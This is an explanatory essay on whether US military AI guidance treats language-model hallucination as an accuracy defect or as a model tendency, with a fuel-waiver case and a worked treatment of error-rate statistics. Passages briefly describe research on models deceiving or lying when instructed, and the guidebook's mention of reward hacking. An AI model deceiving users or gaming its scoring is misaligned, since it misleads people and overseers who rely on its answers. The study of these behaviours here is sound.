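# Hallucination as an accuracy defect or a model tendency in military AI guidance

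## What hallucination is and how a language model produces it

A language model is a computer program that produces text by calculating which words are likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek run on large language models. Most of what they produce reads well and much of it is correct, but some of it is false or unsupported, and the wording often doesn't show which. Researchers call a plausible but false or unsupported statement a hallucination. The name is a loose metaphor. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) note in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the fault differs fundamentally from anything in human perception.

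Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the later journal version of that work. In November 2025 they asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named a closed-end investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none replied that it did not know or asked where the user had seen the letters.

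Armed forces that adopt such systems also take on this problem. Published guidance from defence bodies, most of it American, usually describes hallucination as inaccurate output. Much recent research describes it as something models tend to do under certain conditions. Both descriptions can fit a single answer, which is easier to see with a rough idea of how developers make a language model.

### Training

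Developers build a model in stages. In the first, pretraining, they run the program over a very large body of text and adjust its parameters, the many numbers that determine its output, so that it assigns higher probability to the words that really follow. The probability of a whole passage of n words is then a product:

p(w₁w₂…wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁…wₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one word given all the words before it. (In practice the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) To write an answer, the program picks a next word according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and calculates again. The choice usually involves chance, so the same question can get different answers. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three tries it gave 3 July,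 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, because his birthday is in the autumn.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) points out that pretraining text has no labels marking sentences as true or false, so the model learns only from examples of fluent language. A program can learn from millions of labelled photographs to tell cats from dogs, but no number of photographs would teach it to tell a pet's birthday from its picture, because birthdays follow no pattern. Spelling does follow patterns, and large models rarely misspell. A model can also learn that a date comes after the words "was born on", but the particular date follows no pattern. For a person whom the training text seldom or never mentions, the model still has a probability for every date and picks one. The paper proves, under stated assumptions, that errors of this kind arise even when the training text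 contains no falsehoods.

After pretraining, a model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions, so developers train it further in a stage called post-training. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, a second program learns to predict which answers they prefer, and developers adjust the model towards answers that program scores highly. In another method, an AI system compares the answers instead. A third, direct preference optimisation, adjusts the model directly from the comparisons, without a separate scoring program.

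All of these methods reward preferred answers, and a preferred answer is usually a truer one. Kalai and colleagues cite studies in which each of the three reduced hallucination, including the repetition of conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. They also cite an experiment in which further training on new information first lowered the hallucination rate and then raised it. Overall, however, hallucination has declined. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), which announces an expert report chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, lists hallucinations among the failures that have become less common. They still occur, as the replies about PGGB show.

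### What counts as a hallucination

Researchers have not settled on one definition of hallucination. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) trace how the word's meaning has changed. In machine translation, it first meant a translation unrelated to its source. In summarising, it came to mean any claim that the source document does not support, even a true one. With general-purpose chatbots, it widened again to fluent text that is factually wrong. They argue that every usage assumes some reference for what is true and a rule for which source prevails when sources conflict. Suppose a model is given a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. A user asks where Holmes lives, and the model replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. Someone who studies summaries might mark that as a hallucination because it contradicts the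 passage, while someone who tests general knowledge might mark it correct.

The disagreement affects what researchers measure. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) reviewed 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35 per cent defined it as a confident or plausible error. They also ran a small survey of 24 researchers who were first authors on such papers. Twenty-three thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so.

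OpenAI's definition, "plausible but false statements generated by language models", captures the main idea. It must also include unsupported statements to cover the summary with an extra claim that happens to be true. Fabrication is a narrower term for a hallucination in which the model gives a specific answer without an adequate basis, as with PGGB. Some researchers prefer "confabulation" to "hallucination", as does the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in its official definition. Doctors use "confabulation" for the false stories that some patients with brain damage produce to fill gaps in memory, without meaning to deceive.

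### The fuel waiver and its neighbours

In a hypothetical case, a staff officer asks a chatbot which paragraph of a regulation governs a fuel waiver (permission to depart from a rule on fuel). The regulation has no such paragraph, but the chatbot replies with a paragraph number in the right format and a sentence on what the paragraph allows.

The reply is a hallucination and, on the simplest reading, a fabrication. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for hallucination, gives a similar example. A user asks about a Hong Kong bookstore named Storyhouse, which does not exist, and the model describes its unique collection of novels anyway. Small changes to the officer's case would produce errors that look much the same on the screen but have other causes.

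The model may have copied the number from an error in its training text, such as a misprint in an unofficial handbook. In *HALoGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) traced false statements back to large public collections of training text and sorted them by origin. When models named software packages that do not exist, the researchers often found those names in the text. When models gave US senators the wrong educational affiliations, the text often contained the correct information, but the models had failed to reproduce it. The researchers reserve "fabrication" for errors where the text contained neither the right fact nor the wrong one. They count all of these errors as hallucinations and distinguish them by cause, which requires access to the training text that customers of commercial models rarely have.

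The regulation may instead have contained the paragraph until a revision removed it after the model's training ended. In that case the reply is an outdated fact. Bang and colleagues imagine a model with training text up to September 2023 that gives Tokyo as the site of the latest Summer Olympics. The answer is wrong after the 2024 Paris games, but they don't call it a hallucination because it agrees with the training text. They define factuality as agreement with the world and hallucination as a departure from the training text or the input. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) makes the same distinction. Liu and colleagues would count the Tokyo answer as a hallucination if the reference is the current state of the world. The distinction is useful to whoever has to repair the system, since newer documents can correct an outdated fact. It is of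 little use to the officer, because the cited paragraph is missing from the current regulation either way.

In another version, the officer pastes the whole regulation into the chat, so the model has the answer in its input, unlike in the original case. The model still attributes to the regulation a rule that it does not contain. Most researchers also call this a hallucination, and they label it intrinsic because the output conflicts with a document that the user supplied. An intrinsic hallucination can even be true of the world. If a supplied document places the 2024 Olympics in Cape Town and the user asks what location the document gives, "Paris" conflicts with the document even though the Games were held there.

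A reasoning slip is harder to separate. The model may have the relevant paragraphs but combine them wrongly, and so send the officer to the wrong authority. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) treat the key diagnostic question as whether the model lacked the information or had it and followed the wrong inference. Kim and colleagues propose a test that doesn't require access to the model's internals. They repeat the question with different wording, instructions and settings for the random choice of words. If any version produces the right answer, the information was accessible, and they call the error a semantic illusion. The name comes from a trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, to which people readily answer "two" although they know that it was Noah. If every version produces a confident wrong answer, they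 call the error a confabulation, a stricter use of the word than NIST's.

The researchers got fairly stable labels with about ten rewordings. The labels still depend on which rewordings they tried. An eleventh might bring out the right answer, so their count of confabulations is an upper bound. For the officer's question, the right answer is that the regulation has no such paragraph, and a rewording that brought this out would change the diagnosis.

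The last concept close to hallucination is the deliberate falsehood. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in AI systems, uses a standard definition of lying, which is stating something one believes to be false with the intention that the listener accept it as true. The officer's case requires neither the belief nor the intention, and researchers disagree about whether a model can have them. *The MASK Benchmark* holds that models have beliefs in a meaningful sense. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) leaves intention out of its definition because researchers do not yet know how far the concept applies to language models. It defines deception by its effect on the recipient, typically to the deceiver's benefit. Both works still distinguish deception or dishonesty from plain factual error. Researchers can also create this difference in experiments.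 *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025), for example, instructs a model to mislead, or gives it the role of a salesperson who must sell a product at any cost.

### Four terms from testing

The chatbot could instead have abstained, which means declining to answer, either by saying "I don't know" or by asking for more information. Definitions of abstention vary. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of the subject, includes hedged and partial refusals, while *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test built on unanswerable questions, excludes any reply that answers the question as written without adequate caveats.

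Calibration is how closely a source's stated confidence matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30 per cent chance of rain, it rains about 30 per cent of the time.

A reference set is a fixed collection of questions with answers that experts have approved, against which evaluators grade a model's output.

Retrieval, or retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), means software fetches documents and places them in the prompt (the text the model receives) so that the model can answer from them. In the officer's case, the software would fetch passages of the regulation.

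### Two descriptions of one reply

Someone checking the chatbot's reply against the regulation can call it a wrong answer. The chatbot gave a number when the correct response was that no such paragraph exists, and an evaluator with a reference set would count an error. On this description, the hallucination is an accuracy defect, a shortfall in correct output. Some research takes the same approach. *Can LLMs Lie?* defines the probability of hallucination as one minus the probability of a true answer, on the ground that models typically answer simple questions directly. The formula has no separate term for "I don't know". Describing hallucination this way leads to the questions of how often the system is wrong and how to reduce its error rate.

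It is equally correct to say that the chatbot answered without a basis. Described this way, the hallucination is a sign that the model tends to assert something rather than abstain when it lacks the answer. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* uses "confabulation" for an answer that a model gives despite insufficient knowledge, and links the behaviour to training that rewards fluent answers over abstention. The next question is when the model does this, for example whether the chatbot would also invent a paragraph if the officer asked whether one existed, or if the instructions allowed it to leave the question open.

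"Tendency" here implies no motive, just as none is implied in saying that iron tends to rust in salt water. Showing a tendency takes many replies under varied conditions, whereas one reply is enough to show an error. A number copied from a misprinted handbook would be the same accuracy defect as an invented one, but much weaker evidence of a tendency to fabricate.

If a military user's questions all have answers on file, the share of wrong answers might be most of what that user needs to know about a system. An officer who asks about a paragraph that does not exist might also need to know whether the system will abstain, because an invented paragraph number looks just like a real one.

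## What military guidance says about hallucination

The US Department of Defense has published several documents on hallucination or on testing the kind of system that produces it. Five of them, dated between June 2024 and September 2025, range from an Army-wide memorandum to a set of briefing slides, and they do not share a definition of hallucination. They do not show how allied forces treat the subject. Newer policy may have replaced any of them, and outsiders cannot see internal or classified guidance.

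### The documents and their force

The earliest document is the U.S. Army's *Chief Information Officer Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models*, a memo signed by Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, on 27 June 2024. Generative AI means systems that produce text, images or other content. The memo covers Army headquarters, the commands, the National Guard and the Reserve, and it stays in effect until the Army supersedes it, rescinds it or writes it into regulation. Most of its instructions use "should", which gives commands considerable discretion.

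Garciga's office planned to review the memo every year. In July 2025, Breaking Defense's *Army upgrades policy, technology to secure GenAI* (2025) reported that the Army had upgraded its policy and banned early government language models because they lacked features of its new Army Enterprise LLM Workspace, so the 2024 memo may no longer be the Army's latest position. The other services have their own rules. The U.S. Marine Corps' *United States Marine Corps Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) opens with a statement of purpose that repeats the Army's almost word for word.

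Two of the documents come from the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), the Pentagon's central office for data and AI. In August 2023 the Deputy Secretary of Defense set up a group there called Task Force Lima to develop, evaluate and recommend uses of generative AI across the department. CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary*, from 2024, gives the group's findings and recommendations, including one to close the task force and divide its work among permanent offices. The summary advises those offices but creates no duties for the people who use the systems.

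The other CDAO document is a toolkit for people who run generative AI projects. CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024) announced the toolkit's public launch on 11 December 2024. The toolkit has questions and assessments for project leaders at each stage of a product's life, and adds 33 tools to those in a general AI toolkit from November 2023. CDAO wrote it to help defence organisations apply an earlier memorandum on governing generative AI. CDAO describes the toolkit as a "technical resource", so where it marks items as required, the label probably means that a complete assessment includes them and is unlikely to create a duty by itself.

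The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025) is for government test teams. Test and evaluation is the defence process of measuring whether a system works and what its limits and risks are, and the developmental part happens while engineers are still building it. The guidebook offers what it calls consensus-based guidance, which will probably need updating as the technology changes. It covers machine learning in general and leaves problems specific to generative AI to later releases.

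The fifth document, *Hazard Analysis for RAG-LLM Systems* (Charnetzki and Pomales, 2025), applies the same office's work to language models. It describes how to decide what to test in a system that combines a language model with retrieval. Charnetzki and Pomales worked on the method for MITRE, a non-profit company that runs research centres for the US government, in support of the Pentagon's developmental testing office. The September 2025 slides describe a method still in its pilot stage, so they are not binding, but they give the most detail of the five documents on how to test a chatbot like the one in the fuel waiver case.

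### How the documents define hallucination

The glossary in CDAO's toolkit defines hallucination as "inaccurate but plausible-sounding" output. This definition is close to OpenAI's and covers the invented paragraph number, but it requires the output to be inaccurate. If the chatbot had no information about the regulation and guessed the right paragraph number, it would not have hallucinated under this definition, even though it guessed in the same way and could easily be wrong the next time. The definition would also exclude a true but unsupported claim in a summary.

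The U.S. Army memo instead describes hallucinations as responses that "include or incorporate fabricated data that appears authentic". "Fabricated" refers to where the content came from, so even a guess that happens to be correct can be fabricated. Suppose a chatbot cites a paragraph that was in a regulation until last year. The answer meets the toolkit's definition because it is inaccurate and plausible, but it is hard to call it fabricated, because the paragraph once existed.

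One word in the memo supports only limited conclusions, because the memo gives hallucination just two sentences in a background paragraph, where it appears with biased results as an example of how these tools are fallible. The memo does not explain when or why a model fabricates. Still, its definition describes the officer's problem well, since the invented number looked authentic.

Task Force Lima's summary does not define hallucination. In it, CDAO lists hallucinations as one of several "technical issues", along with security weaknesses, the difficulty of explaining a model's output and the limited techniques for testing. The summary later names them as an example of the "known shortfalls" that hinder wider use. A shortfall, meaning a gap between what a technology does and what its users need, is close to an accuracy defect, but the summary does not mention an error rate.

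Charnetzki and Pomales also use the word without defining it, but they list the ways an output's quality can be unacceptable. It can be incorrect, irrelevant, incomplete, biased, too uniform, "overly certain" or in the wrong form, and it can contain failures of reasoning. An invented paragraph number would count as incorrect, and the chatbot's confident sentence about that paragraph would also count as overly certain. Because these faults are listed separately, a tester could record an answer that was wrong but suitably tentative, or one that was right but more confident than the evidence allowed.

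The fullest official definition of hallucination comes from a civilian agency. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), in the volume on generative AI, uses the word "confabulation" for false content that a system presents with confidence. The term also covers output that departs from the user's prompt or contradicts what the system wrote earlier in the same exchange. NIST would therefore count as confabulation an answer that conflicts with a regulation an officer has pasted into the chat. Charnetzki and Pomales cite this volume as one of the sources for their hazards. The Army memo came out a month before the volume and refers instead to NIST's general AI framework of January 2023.

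### Testing against known answers

CDAO's toolkit gives the clearest example of testing for accuracy. Item 5.1.6 lists benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models, including the reference sets MMLU, SQuAD and HotpotQA. MMLU consists of four-option multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, from law to physics. In SQuAD, the model reads a passage from Wikipedia and answers a question about it. HotpotQA's questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article.

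These tests can measure a model's subject knowledge or its ability to find a fact in a passage, both of which matter to a test team, but most of them have little to do with the fuel waiver. Every MMLU question has a correct option, and none of the options is "I don't know", so guessing when unsure cannot lower a model's score. SQuAD is a partial exception. Its original version contained only questions that the passage answers, but the second version added more than 50,000 that look answerable and are not. A team would learn something about whether the model invents answers only if it ran the second version and reported those questions separately.

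The U.S. Army memo calls for a different kind of test, in which developers try their tools in a controlled environment to ensure that they "operate as expected". The tests should also deal with problems that arise because the output is non-deterministic, meaning that the same question can get different answers. Since one correct reply shows only that a correct reply is possible, a tester would have to ask the same question many times to learn how often the chatbot invents a paragraph. The memo doesn't set a number of repetitions, a measure or a pass mark, which leaves each developer to decide what "as expected" means.

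In the guidebook, the Department of Defense explains why even careful tests of machine learning may not predict performance in use. Outputs are unpredictable in practice, and small changes in the input can alter them. Many models are too complex to inspect, and their behaviour depends in complicated ways on their training data. Developers also change their systems often, so a test result from last month may apply to a version no longer in use. The Department concludes that test teams cannot easily generalise from particular tests to the decisions those tests are meant to support.

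It makes this argument about machine learning as a whole, and it applies directly to the officer's chatbot. Suppose a test team asks the chatbot which paragraph governs each of 50 real waivers and gets 50 correct answers. The team now has good evidence about real waivers but hardly any about what happens when an officer asks for one that does not exist. More questions about real waivers would not help, because none of them tests how the chatbot responds when there is no correct paragraph to cite.

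### A hazard analysis of a retrieval system

Charnetzki and Pomales begin with harm and work back to tests. They adapt Systems Theoretic Process Analysis, a method engineers have long used to find hazards in complex systems, and combine it with diagrams of who does what in the system under test. In their basic diagram, a person enters a query, the system generates an output, and a person then takes an action or makes a decision that may lead to harm. Safeguards between the output and the action, such as a record of where the information came from, should let the user detect a bad output.

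In the officer's case, the query is about the waiver and the output is the invented paragraph. The safeguard has worked if the officer opens the regulation and finds no such paragraph, but if the officer relies on the invented text to approve an unusual fuel request, the error has affected a decision. The diagram is useful because it separates the wrong answer from the failure to notice it, and these problems need different tests.

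They derive six hazard scenarios from this diagram and from published lists of AI risks. Two concern people misusing the system, on purpose or not, and a third concerns unacceptable content in reply to a harmless question. In the other three, poor output goes undetected, the user cannot correct it, or the user relies on the system too much or too little. To show how a team would rank the scenarios, they use the example of a fictional analyst who studies business competitors with a retrieval system. AI specialists rate how likely each hazard is on technical grounds, and users rate how badly it would damage the mission. Only undetected poor output receives the top rating from both groups.

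Several of the specialists' questions for that scenario are about how the system will be used. They ask whether users will set complex reasoning tasks, whether the stored documents contradict one another, whether those documents answer users' questions directly or require inference, and how users will judge whether an output is good enough. A system that searches one current regulation for existing paragraphs would do fairly well in this assessment, unlike a system that uses the same language model to draw conclusions from conflicting reports.

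The tests depend on how much access the testers have. At the level of the whole system, testers observe whether users catch bad outputs. At the next level down, they grade the system's answers for correctness and relevance. With more access, they can also examine retrieval and generation separately, such as by checking whether an answer is faithful to the passages the software retrieved. At the level of the language model alone, testers consult "benchmarks and model cards for task performance and hallucinations". A model card is a developer's description of a model, usually with test results.

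The slides mention hallucinations by name only at this last level, which is meant to help a team choose between candidate models. The evidence is general, and much of it comes from the company that supplies the model. A team can use it to rule out a poor candidate, but not to predict how the chosen model will handle Army regulations, a particular set of instructions and the way an officer phrases questions. Teams have to find that out by grading answers at the higher levels.

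Charnetzki and Pomales think it can be effective to compare outputs with answers that experts have written. The experts could include questions about paragraphs that don't exist and record "there is no such paragraph" as the approved answer. An invented answer would then count as a failure of correctness. Charnetzki and Pomales don't call for such questions, though their method allows them. The grading measures they list also don't cover the fault they call "overly certain". Correctness, relevance and faithfulness are about what an answer contains, and two answers with the same content can differ greatly in how sure they sound. The slides use the word "calibration" only for users, who are well calibrated when they rely on the system as much as it deserves.

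### Checking, guardrails and better models

These documents usually address hallucination by having a person check the output. The U.S. Army memo defines hallucination and then immediately calls for a "robust review process", which may include human expertise. It advises users to "distrust and verify all outputs prior to use". Under the memo, users are not inherently responsible for what the tool produces, but they are responsible for any product or decision they make with its help. They should also label documents that contain its output. Item 3.1.8 of CDAO's toolkit addresses the same concern and contains a question about how operators will be able to double-check the system's output.

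This is good advice for the officer, because the regulation is a public document with numbered paragraphs and a search would expose the invention in a minute or two. Other outputs are harder to verify. If a chatbot summarises 200 pages of reports, a full check means reading all 200 pages, which the officer might as well have done at the start. The instruction to verify everything covers both cases, but it is clearer about who is to blame for an error than about how to find one. How well reviewers find such errors in practice is an empirical question.

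The documents also propose safeguards in the software. The Army memo suggests that tools may need guardrails, which are controls around the model that block or limit harmful output. Charnetzki and Pomales want users to be able to see where an answer came from, override it and fall back on another way of doing the work. Retrieval is also partly a safeguard, and they advise testers to probe the model limits it was meant to overcome.

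Task Force Lima placed more hope in better models. In its summary, CDAO reports that commercial and academic developers are already beginning to deal with hallucinations. It recommends that the department use commercial solutions and keep its own research for military tasks that those solutions do not serve well enough. Hallucination has declined since then, so this was a reasonable bet, but it depends on what developers choose to improve. A model can become more accurate because it knows more, and still invent an answer whenever its knowledge runs out. A buyer who sees only the overall improvement cannot tell whether this tendency has changed.

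The summary also gives advice that does not depend on better models. It advises leaders to use generative AI only where it is well suited, and users to understand its limits before relying on it where safety or security is at stake. The toolkit includes a screening guide to help project leaders decide whether generative AI is the right technology. For the officer, an ordinary search of the regulation might have been the better tool, because it would have correctly returned no result.

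### Passages about causes and behaviour

CDAO's toolkit defines hallucination by its inaccuracy, but item 3.1.6 also includes a question about how operators will come to understand the danger of hallucinations and their causes. An error rate alone would not give them that understanding. An operator who knew that a model generates a likely date when it has no record of the real one would be more careful with questions about obscure people. Item 3.2.6 mentions training on feedback, which can affect whether the model's output acknowledges that it lacks an answer.

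The toolkit's item 5.1.13, which it marks as required, is about calibration. Calibration measures how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right, which an error rate leaves out. In an invented example, two chatbots each answer 100 questions and get 80 right, so both have an error rate of 20 per cent. Chatbot A states 95 per cent confidence in every answer, which is 15 points too high and doesn't help a user tell which answers to doubt. Chatbot B states 95 per cent confidence in 80 of its answers, of which 76 (95 per cent) are right, and 20 per cent confidence in the other 20, of which 4 (20 per cent) are right, so its confidence matches its results exactly.

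An officer would be much better off with B, because most of its errors come with a warning. A project leader who took the calibration item seriously would therefore learn something that the toolkit's definition of hallucination does not cover. But a well-calibrated chatbot does not necessarily abstain. B answered all 100 questions, including the 20 on which it was nearly always wrong. A designer would still have to decide how confident the chatbot must be before it answers.

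Some of the Pentagon's general AI vocabulary also covers model behaviour. In CDAO's lexicon of AI terms, "alignment" measures whether models reflect human preferences or values in their "behaviors and outputs". The entry on the alignment problem suggests that a system may give responses people do not want because it optimises for answers that are easy to produce. Neither entry is about hallucination, but they show that CDAO has terms for the idea that training can push a model towards a certain kind of response.

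The guidebook goes further in this direction, although it leaves generative AI for later. It discusses worst-case behaviour, the "potential for undesired behaviors", and reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. An average error rate reveals little about any of these, because a system with a very low average can still behave badly under rare conditions, and one that has learned to exploit its scoring will look better than it is. The Department of Defense also lists calibrated trust and emergent behaviour among the subjects test teams should examine early.

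A test team could apply these ideas to a chatbot, but the guidebook does not do so. It leaves a fuller treatment of generative AI and reinforcement learning to future releases. Test teams will need guidance on both to examine a chatbot's tendency to guess, because developers train chatbots partly by reinforcement learning.

NIST and the hazard analysis by Charnetzki and Pomales make the plainest statements about cause. NIST describes confabulation as a natural result of how generative models predict likely words. Charnetzki and Pomales write that hazards can come from poor performance "or because of the nature of how these types of models are trained". That sentence distinguishes a system that does its job badly from one that does what its training encouraged, though it is about hazards in general. The tests they list mostly measure performance.

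One provision of the Army memo would help identify the causes of hallucination. It says developers should document where their training data came from before they build or adjust a model. An investigator could use these records to tell whether an error was copied from the training data or originated in the model. But the Army also encourages developers to use existing models where practical, and commercial models seldom come with such records, so testers can usually learn about the cause only from how the model behaves.

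### How far the accuracy description prevails

The documents treat hallucination as an accuracy defect more in their tests than in their definitions. Only the toolkit defines hallucination by inaccuracy. The Army defines it by fabrication, and the other three documents don't define it. The tests mostly compare a model's answers with known ones. The hazard analysis, which lists hallucinations as something to test for, recommends benchmarks and model cards. Several of the documents mention the causes of hallucination or the behaviour of models, but they rarely propose a test for either.

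There are practical reasons for this. Benchmarks are cheap, produce numbers that a programme manager can compare, and require no access to a model's internals. Charnetzki and Pomales observe that existing lists of AI risks often describe hazards in ways that testers cannot turn into tests, especially with limited access. A tendency to fabricate is easy to describe but takes more work to measure.

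The gap matters most for questions that have no answer on file. The Army memo, the Task Force Lima summary and the hazard analysis do not ask testers to measure how often a system abstains when it should. The toolkit's calibration item comes closer, and a project leader could extend it to cover abstention. Otherwise, a team could follow all of this guidance and still approve the officer's chatbot without learning that it invents paragraphs.

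| Document | Definition of hallucination | Measure | Remedy | Recognition of cause or tendency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Army memo, June 2024 | Fabricated data that appears authentic | Controlled tests that allow for varying output; no set measure | Human review, verification of all outputs, guardrails | Definition refers to fabrication; no account of why it happens |
| CDAO, Task Force Lima summary, 2024 | None; a technical issue and known shortfall | None specified; testing techniques described as limited | Suitable uses, informed users, better commercial models | Limits matter more in some uses than in others |
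| CDAO, generative AI toolkit, December 2024 | Inaccurate but plausible-sounding output | Benchmarks such as MMLU, SQuAD and HotpotQA; calibration | Double-checking by operators who understand the danger | Asks about causes and about training on feedback |
| Department of Defense guidebook, February 2025 | Generative AI left to later releases | General methods for machine learning | Early and continuing involvement of test teams | Worst-case behaviour, reward hacking, undesired behaviours |
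| Charnetzki and Pomales, September 2025 | None; separate entries for incorrect and overly certain output | Benchmarks and model cards; grading of answers; user tests | Visible sources, checking, override and fallback | Traces some hazards to how developers train models |

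## What an error rate measures and what it leaves out

The error rate is the share of all test questions that a system answers wrongly. A team can calculate it by comparing the system's answers with a reference set, an approach that Charnetzki and Pomales think can be effective for military retrieval systems. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which invited comments on a draft guide until 31 March 2026, describes consistent practices for such tests as "only beginning to emerge".

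### How a reference-set test works

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger population of possible questions. The score on the sample then estimates the score on the whole population, just as a poll of 1,000 voters estimates opinion in a country. For a chatbot that answers questions about Army regulations, the population might be every question staff officers will ask it next year. Nobody has that list, so a test team has to approximate it, for example with questions officers have asked an older system.

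Someone then has to decide which answers count as correct. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes how this was done for 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. A program built on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote questions from authoritative publications, then revised or dropped any that were ambiguous. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many possible answers, so the program changed it to ask for a Privy Council case decided in 2020. People reviewed and validated the questions. On a military test, subject experts would more likely write the answers themselves.

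The evaluators next put the questions to the model under fixed conditions. Jackson and colleagues allowed no documents or search tools, and they told each model that admitting ignorance was better than giving a wrong answer.

Another model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared each answer with the approved one and marked it correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. Human graders could do this too, but 6,000 answers from each of 36 models would take them a long time. The grading rules have to settle many small cases. For example, a grader may accept a rounded figure, but a section or version number must match exactly, so "1.5" is incorrect when the approved answer is version 1.5.0. A chatbot that cites the paragraph next to the right one also gets no credit.

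### How much the rate can vary by chance

Suppose a chatbot gets 9 of 100 questions wrong. Another 100 questions from the same population would probably give a slightly different figure, so evaluators should report an interval around the rate. Miller gives the usual formula for the standard error, which is the typical size of this chance variation:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the observed rate and n is the number of questions. The 95 per cent interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the rate to 1.96 above it. For 9 errors in 100 questions, the standard error is 2.9 percentage points and the interval is about 3 to 15 per cent. For 90 errors in 1,000, the interval is about 7 to 11 per cent. If a team repeated the whole test many times, about 95 per cent of the intervals should contain the true rate.

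Such intervals often show that the differences behind a ranking may be due to chance. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for these calculations, re-analyses a public leaderboard and reports that a third of the gaps between adjacent models were not statistically significant.

The formula fails to measure uncertainty when a system makes no errors on a test. Both p and the standard error are then zero, even though 20 answers without an error don't prove that the system never fails. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends other methods, such as the Wilson interval, for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions.

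For a perfect score, a simple rule also gives the upper limit without software. If the true error rate is p, the chance of n correct answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95 per cent limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 per cent. For 300 questions it is about 1 per cent, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is 0.049. In general the limit is close to 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, provided they had more than 30 patients. A chatbot with no errors in 300 questions could still be wrong about once in every 100 answers. At that rate, an office that asked it 2,000 questions a month would receive about 20 wrong answers.

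The calculation assumes that the questions are independent, but test questions often share a source. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) examines this with school mathematics problems made from templates, in which only details such as the numbers change. The score typically varied by 2.7 points between draws of 100 problems from 100 templates, and by 9.2 points when the 100 problems came from only 10 templates. The effect was much smaller with 40 programming tasks, where the variation rose from 7.1 points for a random draw to 9.0 when all the tasks came from two software projects.

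A standard correction divides the number of questions by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of questions from each source and ρ is how similar the results are within a source, from 0 for no special similarity to 1 for identical. Suppose a team writes 30 questions on each of 10 regulations and ρ is 0.1, an invented value. The divisor is 3.9, so the 300 questions are worth about 77 independent ones, and a perfect score would still be consistent with a true error rate as high as roughly 4 per cent.

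Asking each question several times reduces the part of the variation that comes from the model's changing answers, but it cannot replace new questions. In Miller's worked example, four answers per question halve the variance (the square of the standard error), and no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two-thirds.

All these intervals apply to questions like those in the test. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes accuracy on the fixed set of test questions from accuracy on the "broader universe" of similar questions, for which the intervals are wider. If the test covers only paragraphs that exist, even the wider interval does not apply to the officer's question about one that doesn't.

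### Two models with the same error rate

Let u be the share of questions that a model cannot answer. Let f be its fabrication rate, the share of those questions on which it asserts a false answer anyway. If the model is always right on the rest and abstains whenever it does not fabricate, three figures follow:

accuracy = 1 − u

error rate = u × f

abstention rate = u × (1 − f)

The accuracy description of hallucination is based on the product u × f, while the tendency description is based on f alone. Two models with the same product can have very different values of f, as in this invented example.

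| Questions | Model | Cannot answer (u) | Fabrication rate (f) | Accuracy | Error rate | Abstention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test | A | 10% | 90% | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| Test | B | 30% | 30% | 70% | 9% | 21% |
| Field | A | 50% | 90% | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| Field | B | 50% | 30% | 50% | 15% | 35% |

On the test, A looks like the better purchase because it makes no more errors than B and answers many more questions correctly. In the field, where half the questions are beyond both models, A gives three times as many wrong answers as B. A had the same habit of guessing during the test, but it knew enough of the answers that it seldom had to guess.

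The example leaves out several complications. Real models also make mistakes on questions they can answer. If A got 2 per cent of the answerable questions in the test wrong, its error rate would rise by 1.8 points without any fabrication. Models sometimes guess correctly, which makes them look more knowledgeable than they are, and sometimes abstain when they know the answer. The line between what a model can and cannot answer is also blurred, since a model may answer a question correctly only after it is reworded.

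The example also assumes that f stays the same in the field and that both models are unable to answer the same share of field questions. A has broader knowledge, so it might be able to answer more of them than B. But if B could not answer half of the field questions, the share A could not answer would have to be only about 17 per cent for A to match B's error rate of 15 per cent.
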